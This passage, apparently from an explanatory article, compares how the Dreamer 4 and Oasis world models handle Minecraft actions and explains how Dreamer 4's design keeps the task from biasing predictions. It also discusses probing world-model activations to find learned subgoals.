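After the player placed a few blocks, the large Oasis model often added a big structure that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model put the blocks where the player placed them, though inventory items still sometimes changed. The developers chose the tasks, and a skilled player can work around small errors, so the score doesn't measure how accurate the model would be over a whole game. Still, the model has clearly learned a good deal about what actions do.

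In these tests, the player supplied the goals. The same predictions would help a player who wanted to build a wall and one who wanted to knock it down. A model that predicts the consequences of actions can be used to work out which ones lead to a diamond, but an agent also needs a way to rank the diamond above other outcomes and choose those actions.

Hafner and colleagues designed Dreamer 4 so that the policy can use the world model's internal representations, but the current task can't directly affect the world model's predictions. Otherwise the model might learn to predict a diamond whenever the task was to mine one, whatever the agent did. During RL, they also froze the main network and trained only the small parts that choose actions and estimate future reward.

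Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, found that linear probes can read the positions of objects and the score from two world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Shifting the models' activations changed their predictions in the corresponding way. This shows that the models use the information to predict the game, but not that an agent uses it to pursue a goal.

Researchers would learn little from probing Dreamer 4 for its current task, because the prompt list supplies the task as an input. Probing for a step that the prompts leave out, such as placing a furnace when the prompt is for iron ingots, would be more useful. If researchers could read that step from the activations before the agent took out the furnace, and could make the agent skip or repeat the step by changing those activations, they would have found a subgoal that didn't come from the prompt list. The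 agent could still have learned it from the recordings of human players.
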